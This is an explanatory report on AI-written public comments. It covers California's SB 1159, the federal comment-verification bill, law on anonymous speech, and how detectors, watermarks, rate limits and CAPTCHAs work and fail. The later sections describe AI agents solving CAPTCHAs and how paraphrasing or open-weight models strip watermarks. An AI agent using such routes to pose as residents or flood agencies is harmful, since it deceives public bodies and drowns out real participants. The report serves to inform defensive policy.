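California's legislators decided that a comment's origin does matter. Senator Cabaldon wrote SB 1159, nobody in either chamber voted against the final bill, and the governor approved it on 30 September 2026 as chapter 863. It rests on a finding that the state's participation laws assume people with "consciousness, moral agency, deliberative judgment, and membership in the political community". On this view a program has no standing to comment, however good its argument. The full text is in *SB 1159* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker GovBuddy.

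The act changes seven laws covering the meetings of local and state bodies, public and legislative records, state rulemaking and hearings, environmental review, and coastal planning. In each, terms such as "person" and "member of the public" will not include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. People may still use AI for their own dealings with government, including as assistive technology for a disability, provided that the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". A separate section prohibits knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person appeared before an agency, sent it information or otherwise engaged with it. Agencies may, but need not, use certain verification tools to look for AI.

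The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the default under California's rules, because it has no urgency clause or start date of its own. It sets no penalty for breaking the ban on false representation, names no enforcer and gives people whose names are used no right to sue. California's unfair competition statute lets public prosecutors seek civil penalties from businesses that break other laws, so they might be able to use it against a campaign firm, though nobody has yet had the chance to try.

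In its June analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have", since no agency treated AI as a person anyway. The effect probably depends on what the body already owed the sender. The Brown Act does not require a city council to review written comments, so permission to ignore those that machines send adds little. By contrast, a records office has ten days to tell a requester whether it holds records it can disclose, and an agency preparing an environmental report must consider comments that arrive during the review period. If these bodies can show that no person sent a submission, those duties no longer apply to it.

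California generally allows a lawsuit over an environmental report only on grounds that some "person" raised with the agency before it finished its review. If only an unattended AI agent had pointed out a flaw, a developer could argue that no person had raised it, and the courts might then be unable to consider a real defect. A sensible agency would fix the defect anyway, as the argument from reasons implies.

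The volume test is also vague. Five hundred emails about one housing scheme surely exceed ordinary participation, but a reporter who uses AI to send the same records request to every city in California sends each city only one. The act doesn't specify what happens to somebody who exceeds that level. An agency might treat the excess as the work of a machine and ignore it, and the sender would answer that a living person had caused every message. The exception also mentions only natural persons. A newspaper or a residents' association counts as a "person" under the records law and can file requests, but it is unclear from the act how much AI help it may use.

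The ban on false representation applies only to someone who uses AI. Inventing neighbours with a chatbot, as the property executive did in the Heaven nightclub case, would breach it if it happened in California. Typing stolen names by hand would not, and entering them with a simple script probably would not either. The ban also requires that the person act "knowingly", so a firm that sent messages for people who had clicked a button they did not understand could argue that it believed it had their permission.

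### The objections and the replies

Two organisations opposed the bill in the Assembly, and they worried more about officials than about bots. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, pointed out that public officials would decide which comments came from humans without any clear criteria. Advocates have legitimately sent bulk emails for years, but some bulk emails are fraudulent, and the group argued that a public body would probably have to intrude on commenters' privacy to tell them apart accurately. According to the Senate committee's analysis, the group put it more bluntly by saying that Californians shouldn't have to fear a new official response to unwelcome speech: "you're not human, you're an AI".

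The First Amendment Coalition similarly objected that officials who wanted to know whether a requester had used AI would have to interrogate people, some of whom would give up rather than answer. It feared that an agency could simply declare somebody to be an AI and refuse to hand over records or list the comment. It also defended using AI for bulk requests, since researchers and reporters often send the same request to many agencies to learn how common a practice is, and AI is useful for drafting and filing those requests.

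Both groups argued that existing law was enough. An agency can already work with a requester to narrow a request that is too broad or burdensome, and Oakland Privacy observed that city clerks have long dealt with "gadflies" who want to speak on every item. This is their weakest argument, because the power to narrow a broad request does little against thousands of narrow requests filed under different names.

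because a power to narrow one broad request is little help against thousands of narrow ones under different names.

Cabaldon replied that the right of access "cuts both ways", since it depends on a government that can still respond. In the hearing transcript published by CalMatters, he presented the bill as protecting agencies but, more importantly, citizens' right to petition them. The associations of cities and counties argued that automated tools could overwhelm staff and crowd out real members of the public. In their letter, which appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), they asked for a distinction between authentic input and activity that AI generates at scale. They expected the bill to work "with thoughtful refinement". They also claimed that "many" people had disowned the South Coast emails, but the district's records show that three did.

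None of this explains how an official is supposed to tell. The Assembly committee responded to part of the criticism by adding the ban on false representation and an exception for a person's own use of AI, because an earlier version did not distinguish a disabled resident's assistant from a fraudulent swarm. But the final act has no standard of proof, no duty to warn a sender before disregarding a submission and no appeal. Records requesters have some protection because they can sue, and an agency that loses normally pays their legal fees. Somebody whose emailed comment is disregarded may never find out.

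Oakland Privacy also argued that the Brown Act lets people comment without giving a name or address, and that they may use an alias. The Act does bar public bodies from requiring people to register their names to attend a meeting, and cities such as Piedmont apply the same approach to speakers. SB 1159 does not change this. A resident who drafts a comment with AI and signs it "Mill Road Parent" has not falsely represented that a natural person took part, because one did. But a resident who uses AI to send the same comment as ten different parents has probably made such a false representation.

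### What "verify" would mean in the federal bill

Congress has considered a bill, the Comment Integrity and Management Act (H.R. 9643), that would require agencies to check whether comments come from humans. It would apply only to federal agencies, but any council considering a similar rule would face the same difficulties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), the version put to the committee in July, would require the head of an agency to verify, as each electronic comment comes in and "to the greatest extent possible", whether a human being submitted it.

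The bill doesn't define "verify", name a method or set a level of accuracy. The White House budget office would have 240 days to recommend tools and procedures. Each agency would have a year to write its own policy on what to do with a comment that fails the check. The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) summarises the bill as requiring agencies to verify that humans submitted the comments, which is much firmer than the bill's text.

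This check would test only whether a human submitted the comment. A person who pasted in a letter from ChatGPT would pass, and so would a person who filed 5,000 comments by hand under stolen names. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, which the bill defines as large volumes of identical or substantively identical comments from different signatories. They could not use the bill as a reason to give those comments less consideration, and its purpose clause describes them as "a vital part of the regulatory process".

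Comments whose substance came mainly from software would get no label. Instead, the government's auditors would report within two years on how to identify them, so agencies would have to adopt a policy on computer-generated comments up to a year before receiving that guidance.

The committee approved the bill on 22 July by 24 votes to 19. All the votes in favour were Republican and all those against were Democratic, according to Legis1, although Representative Clay Higgins, who introduced the bill, said he had changed the wording to meet the minority's concerns. LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) records no later step, such as a vote by the full House. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stopped in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024). The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early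 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Anonymous speech and petitions in US law

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax outside a meeting at a middle school in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 under a law against unsigned campaign literature. The US Supreme Court ruled in her favour in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), its best-known decision on anonymous political speech. The majority held that freedom of speech includes an author's decision to remain anonymous, and that Ohio could punish fraud directly without banning unsigned leaflets in general.

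*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) doesn't establish that a council must treat signed and unsigned letters alike. Ohio had made it an offence to distribute anonymous campaign literature, whereas a council that gives an unsigned letter less weight doesn't punish the writer. The Court had held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution gives members of the public no right to make officials listen to them. When a body must consider a comment, the duty usually comes from a statute, and that statute is the place to check whether the body may ask for a name.

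*Doe v. Reed* (2010) concerned signatures that officials would count. Campaigners in Washington State had collected them to force a referendum on a law extending the rights of domestic partners, and they tried to stop the state from releasing the signed petitions. The Court accepted that the First Amendment applies because signing a petition expresses a political view. But it held, by eight votes to one, that disclosing the names on such petitions is generally constitutional because the state has a strong interest in the integrity of the process. It left room for exceptions where signers can show a reasonable probability of threats or harassment.

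Part of the Court's reasoning applies closely to synthetic submissions. The Court observed that disclosure can expose forged signatures, and signatures obtained by misleading people about the petition, because the person named is best placed to notice. Publication therefore helps catch failures of both attribution and endorsement. Senator Hunt and others discovered the false Washington sign-ins this way. But publication also identifies tenants who object to their landlords' plans.

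The closer a submission comes to a vote, the stronger the case for requiring a name. Comments have no legal force, unlike referendum signatures, which put a law on the ballot if there are enough of them. A petition that triggers a hearing once 500 residents sign it is close to a vote. Speaking for three minutes at a meeting is not, and a California council that required speakers to identify themselves would be on weak legal ground. Pro-or-con sign-ins fall awkwardly in between. Nobody checked the names in Washington, so the legislature had the drawbacks of a named list without much assurance that the names were real.

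### Named objections and AI declarations in England

English councils, by contrast, commonly refuse anonymous objections to planning applications and publish the objector's name, often with the address, beside the comment. This is partly for fairness to the applicant, who can then see who is objecting and how close they live. The ICO also advises that records requests need a real name to be valid, so the alias that Oakland Privacy defends in California would invalidate a request in England.

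A typed name is weak evidence, however, as Heaven's invented neighbours showed. Unless a council checks names, requiring them mostly deters honest people who have reason to fear being identified. If a council refuses an anonymous letter revealing that a site floods every winter, the flooding is still relevant to the decision, and the council risks a legal challenge if it knows about the flooding and does nothing.

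Iain Gilbey, a planning specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons, suggests a second condition, under which councils would accept representations only if they include a declaration of whether AI was used to write them, in whole or in part. His colleague Sue Chadwick calls for a section on AI in national planning guidance and for changes to the planning procedure order. Amending the order may be unavoidable, because a council could breach it by rejecting a timely and otherwise valid objection that lacked a declaration. Robbie Owen, who specialises in infrastructure planning at the firm, thinks the largest national projects need a separate solution, because they have their own legal regime and a six-month examination that is already short of time.

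The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England, already has guidance on AI in casework evidence, published in September 2024. It expects anyone who has used AI to create or alter material to say so, identify the tool and the information it drew on, and label the affected passages or images. They should also take responsibility for the material's factual accuracy. This last expectation is probably the most useful, because an inspector can hold a person to a statement that they stand behind every fact in a document, whoever drafted it.

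A requirement to disclose AI use is harder to enforce. In the Wiltshire appeal, the inspector could conclude only that an objector had "probably" used AI without declaring it. Honest residents who declare it also risk having an officer read their letters less sympathetically, while the executive who invented Heaven's neighbours would presumably not have declared it. A council that asks for a declaration would do better to ask every sender to confirm that they have read the submission and believe it to be true, and to pass the answer about AI use to the officer who checks the citations.

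## Can AI-written text be recognised, by its style or by a watermark?

A council that doubts someone's answer about whether they used AI can try to check the text itself. An *AI-text detector* is software that estimates from the wording alone whether a machine wrote something. It can be used on any text, but its results are sometimes wrong. A *watermark* is a hidden signal that an AI system puts into its output so that somebody can recognise it later. Checking for a watermark rarely causes a false alarm on a long text, but the watermark exists only if the company behind the AI system added it, and rewriting can remove it.

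### Reading for style

Most people are bad at recognising AI-written text. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which readers distinguished human from AI text with 50 to 55 percent accuracy, when guessing would give 50. In another experiment, readers correctly identified 67 percent of the human-written texts and as few as 32 percent of the AI-written ones. On those figures, they judged about two thirds of each kind to be human-written.

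Elected officials had trouble recognising AI-written text even before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 35,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators, some written by an early language model and the rest by people. Legislators answered the AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often. This result is now mainly of historical interest, since current models write much better.

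Practice helps, though. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer reported in 2025 that the majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong on only one of 300 articles. A planning officer who has read hundreds of ChatGPT objections may therefore be a better judge than the averages suggest. But nobody seems to have tested planning officers, and the study's articles were much longer than most comments.

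Some detectors measure how predictable a text is, which can reveal small differences that a reader wouldn't notice. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one of the likelier ones. The detector calculates these probabilities for a finished text. After "I am writing to express my", for example, a model gives "concern" a high probability, and a letter made up almost entirely of such likely choices looks like a model's work. Suvanto and colleagues describe a variation in which a model rewrites the text and the detector measures how much has changed, because models tend to change human prose more than AI prose.

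A second family of detectors uses classifiers trained on many human and AI texts to tell the two apart. Pangram, a commercial detector of this kind, divides a document into short passages, classifies each one and reports the fraction labelled AI-written.

Suvanto and colleagues built a simpler classifier whose reasoning a person can inspect. They took 1,400 human texts in each language from 2014 to 2020, had a model summarise each one, and then had models write new texts from the summaries. Using the classifier trained on both sets, they found a steady rise in undisclosed AI use in both parliaments from 2022. They argue that when an accusation could harm someone, the accuser should be able to see what the verdict was based on. But related work they cite found that such verdicts usually depend on many features, each contributing a little. This makes the classifier hard to evade by changing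 a few words, but it would also make the verdict hard to explain to an angry resident.

### How often detectors are wrong

Detectors have done well in the best recent tests. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared several commercial detectors with an open-source one, which did worse than the rest. Only Pangram kept false alarms to 0.5 percent of human texts while still catching nearly all the AI text. It also worked well on passages of 50 words or fewer, and on AI text rewritten by "humanisers", tools designed to get it past detectors.

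In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government sources. It flagged almost nothing in the 864 documents from 2021, before chatbots were in general use, so it seldom mistook official prose for AI-written text. By 2026 it flagged an average of 5 percent of the text in the American documents and 7 percent in the Chinese ones. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that detectors can be brittle and that nobody should make confident claims about a single document. Pangram helped fund the study.

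AI-written text is probably harder to detect in letters to a council than in these documents, because the letters are short. Suvanto and colleagues note that detectors misclassify short texts more often, and they discarded Swedish motions of fewer than 2,000 characters before testing their own classifier. Hayward's comment form allows 500 characters, and a pro-or-con sign-in may contain no prose.

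Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, also proved a theoretical limit on how well any detector can do. If a detector compares one AI text and one human text, each picked at random, the chance that it rates the AI text as more machine-like can't exceed 1/2 + D − D²/2. Here D measures how much the two kinds of writing differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If D is 0.2, even the best possible detector gets the pair in the right order at most 68 percent of the time. Longer texts raise D because they give the two kinds of writing more room to differ, so the limit is lower for short submissions, such as a two-line email about a bus stop.

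When a person and a chatbot both contribute to a text, there may be no correct answer to whether it is AI-written. A resident might write a letter and ask a chatbot to fix the grammar, or give it three points and accept the letter it writes. Atkinson and O'Bryan say detectors still need to get better at telling drafting apart from editing or summarising. A flag on Margaret Ellis's letter therefore can't show whether she only had her spelling corrected or never read the letter.

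Detectors may also wrongly flag some residents' writing more often than others'. In 2023 Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61 percent as AI-written. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple sentences, which are easy for a language model to predict. Those detectors are obsolete and newer ones probably do better, but Suvanto and colleagues still cite concerns about bias against second-language and neurodivergent writers. There seems to be no published false-alarm rate for second-language residents writing to a council.

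A council can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on its own letters. Letters from before November 2022 are almost certainly written by humans, and both studies used older texts as a check. If a records officer runs 300 letters from 2019 through a detector, any flag is almost certainly a false alarm. Even with no flags, the true rate could be as high as about 1 percent, which would mean 200 people wrongly flagged in 20,000 human-written letters. The officer would also need to check that data-protection rules allow the council to send residents' letters to a commercial company.

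The EU's code of practice on AI content seems to reflect these doubts. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the code made it optional for AI companies to offer tools that detect unmarked AI content, because such tools weren't yet mature enough.

### What a flag is worth

A detector with a low error rate can still lead to many wrong accusations. Suppose a school board receives 1,000 comments, 100 of them written by AI, and its detector catches 90 percent of the AI comments but wrongly flags 5 percent of the human ones. It will flag 90 AI comments and 45 of the 900 human ones, so people wrote a third of the flagged comments.

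The proportion of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how much of the text AI wrote. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 comments, the detector would flag 18 of them along with 49 human comments, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong. If AI wrote half, there would be 450 correct flags and 25 wrong ones. In the original example, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent would do much better, wrongly flagging four or five people alongside the 90 correct flags.

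An average false-alarm rate can also hide who is wrongly flagged. Suppose 100 of the 900 human commenters are writing in a second language, and the detector flags 25 of them but only 20 of the other 800. The overall rate is still 5 percent, but a board that ignored flagged comments would ignore a quarter of the parents writing in a second language. Some of the 90 correctly flagged comments would also come from parents who used a chatbot and meant every word.

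Detectors are more useful for estimating how much of a batch of comments AI wrote than for judging a single letter. If a detector flags a share F of all comments, correctly flags a share C of AI comments and wrongly flags a share W of human ones, then the share that AI wrote is about (F − W) / (C − W). In the school board's case that is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10 percent, which matches the true share. The board can make this estimate without deciding who wrote any particular comment. Such estimates could replace the staff impressions that Newport and the English planning authorities now rely on, as long as the council has measured C and W on letters like its own.

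A flag on a single letter can still be a reason to look further, as it was in the Heaven nightclub case.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark doesn't depend on AI prose having a recognisable style. The best-known method comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland.

1. The AI company chooses a secret key, which is just a long number.
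2. Before the model picks each token, software combines the key with the token just before it and uses the result to split the model's vocabulary into two parts, usually called green and red. The split looks random and changes with every preceding token, so there is no fixed list of suspicious words for a reader to notice.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then chooses as usual. It can still pick a red token if that fits much better.
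4. Later, somebody with the key works out the split again at each position in the text and counts the green tokens.
5. They compare the count with what chance would give. A person who knows nothing of the key will land on green about as often as the size of the green part implies.

When a chatbot writes "The bus stop on Mill Road is…", the next word could be "vital", "essential" or "important". If the key puts "vital" in the green part of the vocabulary, the bonus makes that word somewhat more likely. But after "Mill" the model has hardly any alternative to "Road", so the bonus has almost no effect there. Names, addresses and quotations therefore carry little of the watermark.

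The comparison with chance is a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above the average. When half the vocabulary is green, a text of T tokens with G green ones has

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

For 130 green tokens out of 200, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or 4.2. For 26 out of 40, the share of green tokens is also 65 percent, but z is only 1.9. The table shows how much length matters. The last column assumes 20,000 human comments of the same length, roughly the number of emails the South Coast air regulator received.

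| Tokens in the text | Green tokens | z-score | Chance that a human text scores as high | False alarms in 20,000 human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (about 30 words) | 26 | 1.9 | about 3 percent | about 580 |
| 100 (about 75 words) | 65 | 3.0 | about 0.13 percent | about 27 |
| 200 (about 150 words) | 130 | 4.2 | about 1 in 90,000 | fewer than 1 |

These chances come from the usual bell-curve approximation, which slightly understates them for short texts. An exact calculation for 26 out of 40 gives 4 percent, or about 800 false alarms.

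A regulator could avoid the false alarms by treating a text as marked only if its z-score is at least 4. But a 40-token comment would then need 33 green tokens, so an ordinary marked comment with 26 would be missed. If 65 percent of its tokens are green, a text needs about 178 tokens to reach a z-score of 4. Hayward's 500 characters hold about 125 tokens.

Short comments can be tested together, however. If 500 comments of 40 tokens each came through one campaign platform, they would contain 20,000 tokens in total, and a green share of 65 percent would give a z-score above 40. That would leave no real doubt that AI had written much of the batch, though it wouldn't identify which comments. The person checking would have to choose the batch before looking at the results and count repeated phrases only once, because copies of one sentence aren't separate evidence.

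### Which systems mark text, and what removes the mark

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, using a method called SynthID. OpenAI said that year that it had built a text watermark but had not released it, partly because it was concerned that the mark might stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI as a writing aid.

The EU's AI Act has since made marking a legal duty. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting that duty. By 18 November 2026, signatories to its section on marking included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that signatories must watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, so any comment that fits into Hayward's form would be exempt.

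A signature is a promise, though, and doesn't prove that a particular chatbot's text carries a mark today. It also isn't yet clear how reliable the new marks are. Companies will test their own at first because no common benchmarks exist, according to Garina (2026) in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*.

Rewriting weakens a mark because each replacement token has only an even chance of being green. Suppose a sender pastes a marked letter into another tool that replaces half the tokens. The green share falls from 65 percent to about 57.5 percent, and in a 200-token letter the z-score drops from 4.2 to 2.1. The letter would have to be about 710 tokens long, or more than 500 words, to reach a score of 4 again. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a similar figure in experiments reported in a second 2023 paper. After people had heavily paraphrased marked text, it took about 800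 tokens on average to detect the mark with a very low rate of false alarms. Google says in its developer documentation that its mark survives light editing, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

A campaign firm could avoid a watermark without rewriting any text by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The software that runs the model adds the bonus for green tokens, and whoever runs that software can remove this step. The EU's duty covers open-source systems, but it applies to providers and can't stop a user from removing the step. The drafters of the code also softened their requirements for marking in the model itself. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models, are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

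A council may not be able to check a text for a watermark even when it has one. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) reports that the code lets companies restrict their tools for detecting text watermarks to verified experts, because these marks are less reliable. The experts include market surveillance authorities, the police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups. Councils aren't named, though one might ask a local university or newspaper to check. Even then, the checker would have to try each company's tool in turn. Companies that signed the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together.

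Companies could also log what their systems write and check submitted texts against the log. *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a note from the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, describes logging as better suited to text than to pictures or sound, but the code itself leaves logging optional. A log would help with short comments, where a watermark is weak. However, the company would be storing what people asked a chatbot to write to their council, and some of them would reasonably object.

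### Signed metadata for video and sound

Recorded testimony can carry a stronger kind of evidence. C2PA, a technical standard written by a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed record to a file. The record can show which device or program made the file, when, and what edits followed. The program computes a fingerprint of the content, adds it to the record and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if somebody later alters a frame, the fingerprint no longer matches. Plain text pasted into a form or an email has no place for such a record, so under the EU code a watermark alone is enough for free-form text, while images, video and audio should generally have both a watermark and a signed record.

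Suppose a resident sends a planning committee a video about flooding in her street. If the file carries a valid record from an AI company, the clerk can tell which system made or altered it. If it carries a valid record from a camera, the clerk has fairly good evidence that the camera recorded it and nobody has changed it since. But neither record reliably shows who is speaking, whether she lives in the street or whether the water came from this winter's storm. A camera will also attach a valid record to footage of a fake video playing on a screen.

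Most genuine videos have no provenance record. Many apps strip metadata when people upload or forward a file, and filming the screen also removes the record. A clerk should therefore ask for the original file and draw no conclusion if the record is missing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) quotes the author of California's marking law, who warns that labelling some content leads people to assume that everything unlabelled is authentic. Live testimony is harder to check, because a phone line carries no file metadata and a video call re-encodes the picture. An inaudible watermark might survive the call, but the clerk would need the right company's tool to find it.

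### The California tool doesn't read text

California's SB 1159 lets agencies look for AI with a "disclosure verification tool" that meets the requirements of the state's AI Transparency Act. That act requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce and to offer a free tool for finding the marks. SB 1000 (chapter 861 of 2026), which contains the act's latest amendments, became law on the same day as SB 1159 and took effect immediately.

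Under the enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, the tool must let a user assess whether "image, video, or audio content" came from the company's system. The act counts text generators as generative AI systems, but its duties to mark content and provide a tool cover only images, video and audio. A clerk facing 20,000 emails therefore couldn't use the tool to check their text. The earlier version, given in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.2* (2026), called it an "AI detection tool" and covered the same three media.

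SB 1159 doesn't forbid agencies to use commercial text detectors. But an agency that disregarded a comment because of one could not cite legislative approval for that kind of tool, and its decision would be subject to the error rates described above.

The tool may help where a body accepts recordings. SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million monthly users, so smaller AI companies now have to comply. The hidden mark must include the company, the system and version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. A city attorney or county counsel can sue a company that fails to comply for $5,000 per violation per day. Each company's tool only has to detect that company's content, but an agency can call it from its own software instead of visiting a website.

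Until 2029 the act exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as a synthetic voice for somebody who can't speak. After that, their marks must identify them as assistive. When a council receives testimony in such a voice, the mark will show that it probably comes from a disabled resident using an aid. More marks are due before then, as new duties begin for large online platforms on 1 January 2027 and for makers of cameras and recorders on 1 January 2028, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

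### The European rule covers text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text, pictures, video and sound in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) includes a statement by the chairs of the group that wrote the EU's marking rules, who described them as aligned with California's. But California's law does not cover text, and for a body that mostly receives emails, that difference matters more than the similarities.

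The marking duty exempts AI translation, spelling and grammar correction and minor polishing, but covers summaries and substantial rewrites, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). An objection written in Polish and translated into English by AI for an Irish council would therefore not need a mark. A style detector might still flag it, so the watermark would be the fairer test here.

Faegre Drinker notes that the UK has no equivalent duty. The European one applies where people use the output in the EU, wherever the company is based. An English council benefits only if companies mark text for everyone, which some may find simpler than marking it only for people in the EU.

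A separate part of Article 50 may be more useful to local bodies. The European Commission (2026) says in its guidelines that AI agents dealing with people, including those that manage correspondence, must disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. Suppose a resident's agent objects to every housing application under a standing instruction. If its maker has complied, each objection would include the resident's name and a statement that an agent sent it. A clerk could read that without any tool, and could write to ask the resident whether they had seen the objection. The clerk would still need to check the name, since the agent would be passing on whatever its user had told it, though the Commission suggests digital credentials that would let an agent prove its identity. The disclosure isn't necessary if a person properly reviews the message and sends it themselves.

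### What a perfect mark would prove

Even if every AI system marked its text, no one could remove the mark and every clerk could read it without error, a marked letter would prove only that an AI system had composed the wording. The mark would establish authorship, but none of the other five properties.

A letter that Ellis had a chatbot draft would carry the same watermark as one that a stranger generated and signed with her name, and a forgery typed by hand would carry none. The watermark also would not show whether a person or a program sent a letter, whether 5,000 letters came from one person or 5,000, where the senders lived, or whether they had read the text.

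An AI company could in principle hide an account number in the watermark, which would help a regulator check uniqueness by showing that one account had produced all 5,000 letters. But in California the tool must not reveal personal information unless the person has expressly agreed, and under the EU's guidelines marks should show how content was made, not who made it. These rules protect people such as a tenant complaining about a landlord, but they also mean that a council that wants to know who sent its letters, or how many people did, will need another method.

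## How much do rate limits, bot tests and confirmation messages stop?

If a public body can't tell who sent a letter from its wording, it can still look at how the letter arrived. It can limit how many submissions it accepts from one source, test whether a person is filling in its form, or write back to the person named to confirm they sent the letter. These measures cost much less than checking identity documents. A sender with a little money can get past most of them, but many floods of submissions probably come from people who wouldn't bother.

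### What a rate limit counts

A *rate limit* caps how many submissions a body accepts from one source in a given time. Software can't count people directly, so it counts a stand-in, usually a network address, an account or an email address.

A network address identifies a connection to the internet. Suppose a council accepts at most five submissions an hour from each address during a 14-day consultation. A program that runs day and night can send 1,680 submissions from one address (5 × 24 × 14) and 20,160 from twelve, about as many as the South Coast air regulator received by email. But if thirty residents use the library's connection to comment over a three-hour evening, the form will accept at most fifteen of their submissions. If they all comment in the hour after a public meeting, it will accept five.

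A tighter limit doesn't fix this. With a limit of five submissions a day per address, an attacker would need 286 addresses to send 20,000 submissions, but at most five residents could submit from the library in an evening. The attacker can rent more addresses, which the library probably can't do. Some services route traffic through ordinary home connections, and hCaptcha (2026), a company that sells bot tests, estimates that website firewalls miss over 90 percent of requests sent this way. Mobile phone operators also put many customers behind one address, so the limit can count many unrelated people as one person.

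Network addresses are more useful for investigating a flood afterwards. Unmitigated Risk points out that the city where an address is registered proves little, and that it's better to check whether the address belongs to a home internet provider, a data centre or a service that hides its customers' locations. A body can do this only if it keeps its server logs. The public data on the Washington sign-ins contained no network addresses, and the blogger didn't know whether the legislature had kept any.

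A limit per email address stops someone who clicks submit twice. But anybody who owns a web domain can create thousands of mailboxes on it, while a couple who share one mailbox count as one person. The strength of a limit per account depends on how people register. If the public body asks only for an email address, the limit is no stronger than a limit per email address. The body needs a document check or a cryptographic credential to enforce a limit per person against somebody who invents names.

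These limits on web forms don't affect ordinary email, which the Midlands resident used to send 500 messages. A form that refused the sixth planning objection in an hour could put an English council in breach of its duty to consider every objection that arrives in time. It would be safer to accept everything and hold any submissions over the limit until the sender confirms them or a clerk looks at them.

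### How well bot tests work

The Washington sign-in form used a CAPTCHA, a puzzle whose name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the idea as economic. The task should take a person almost no effort but be expensive for a program, so that anyone who sends thousands of forms runs up a bill.

Invisible bot tests score visitors without giving them a puzzle. A script on the page bases the score on signals such as how the visitor moves the pointer and types, which browser they use and whether their network address has a bad reputation. The website's operator decides which scores to accept.

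AI agents were fairly bad at CAPTCHAs in 2025. The best agent in *Open CaptchaWorld*, a test with 20 kinds of puzzle, solved 40 percent of the puzzles, while people solved 93 percent. Late that year, three leading models passed Google's picture test in 28 to 60 percent of trials, according to *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* by Roundtable, which sells a competing bot test.

AI agents have improved a lot since then, but unevenly. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents in the first half of this year, and four solved every distorted-text puzzle. The best agent averaged 90 percent across ten kinds of puzzle and 62 percent on harder versions. When the test also checked whether the clicks and drags made sense as a way of solving the puzzle, that agent's score fell to 24 percent, and the highest score by any agent was 45 percent.

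In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 cleared all 48 levels of a web game that parodies bot tests, according to *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 爱范儿. The same month, Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) quoted an account of a Claude model that kept rechecking a simple odd-one-out puzzle until the challenge expired. Anthropic restricts access to that model because it is so capable.

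Researchers can still design puzzles that separate people from machines. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people solved 98.8 percent of the puzzles at the first attempt, while AI agents mostly failed. But the agents tested date from the start of 2026, and a council usually uses whatever puzzle its form supplier provides.

A low pass rate on a bot test doesn't protect a form by itself, because a program can try again. An agent that succeeds 45 percent of the time needs 2.2 attempts per submission on average, so 20,000 submissions would take about 44,000 attempts. A rate limit that locks out a connection after several failures slows this down.

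Invisible tests have the same weakness. *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, published by Roundtable, compared five of them, including Roundtable's own product, and their detection rates ranged from 33 to 87 percent. Even at 87 percent, about 2,600 of 20,000 automated submissions would get through on the first try.

Even if no machine could solve a CAPTCHA, an attacker could pay people to solve enough of them for 20,000 submissions for only $20 to $60, at the rates human solvers charge. The tests can still reduce automated traffic. hCaptcha, which sells them, says it regularly sees attack traffic fall by 70 to 90 percent. That is plausible, since a lot of automated traffic isn't aimed at any particular site and moves on.

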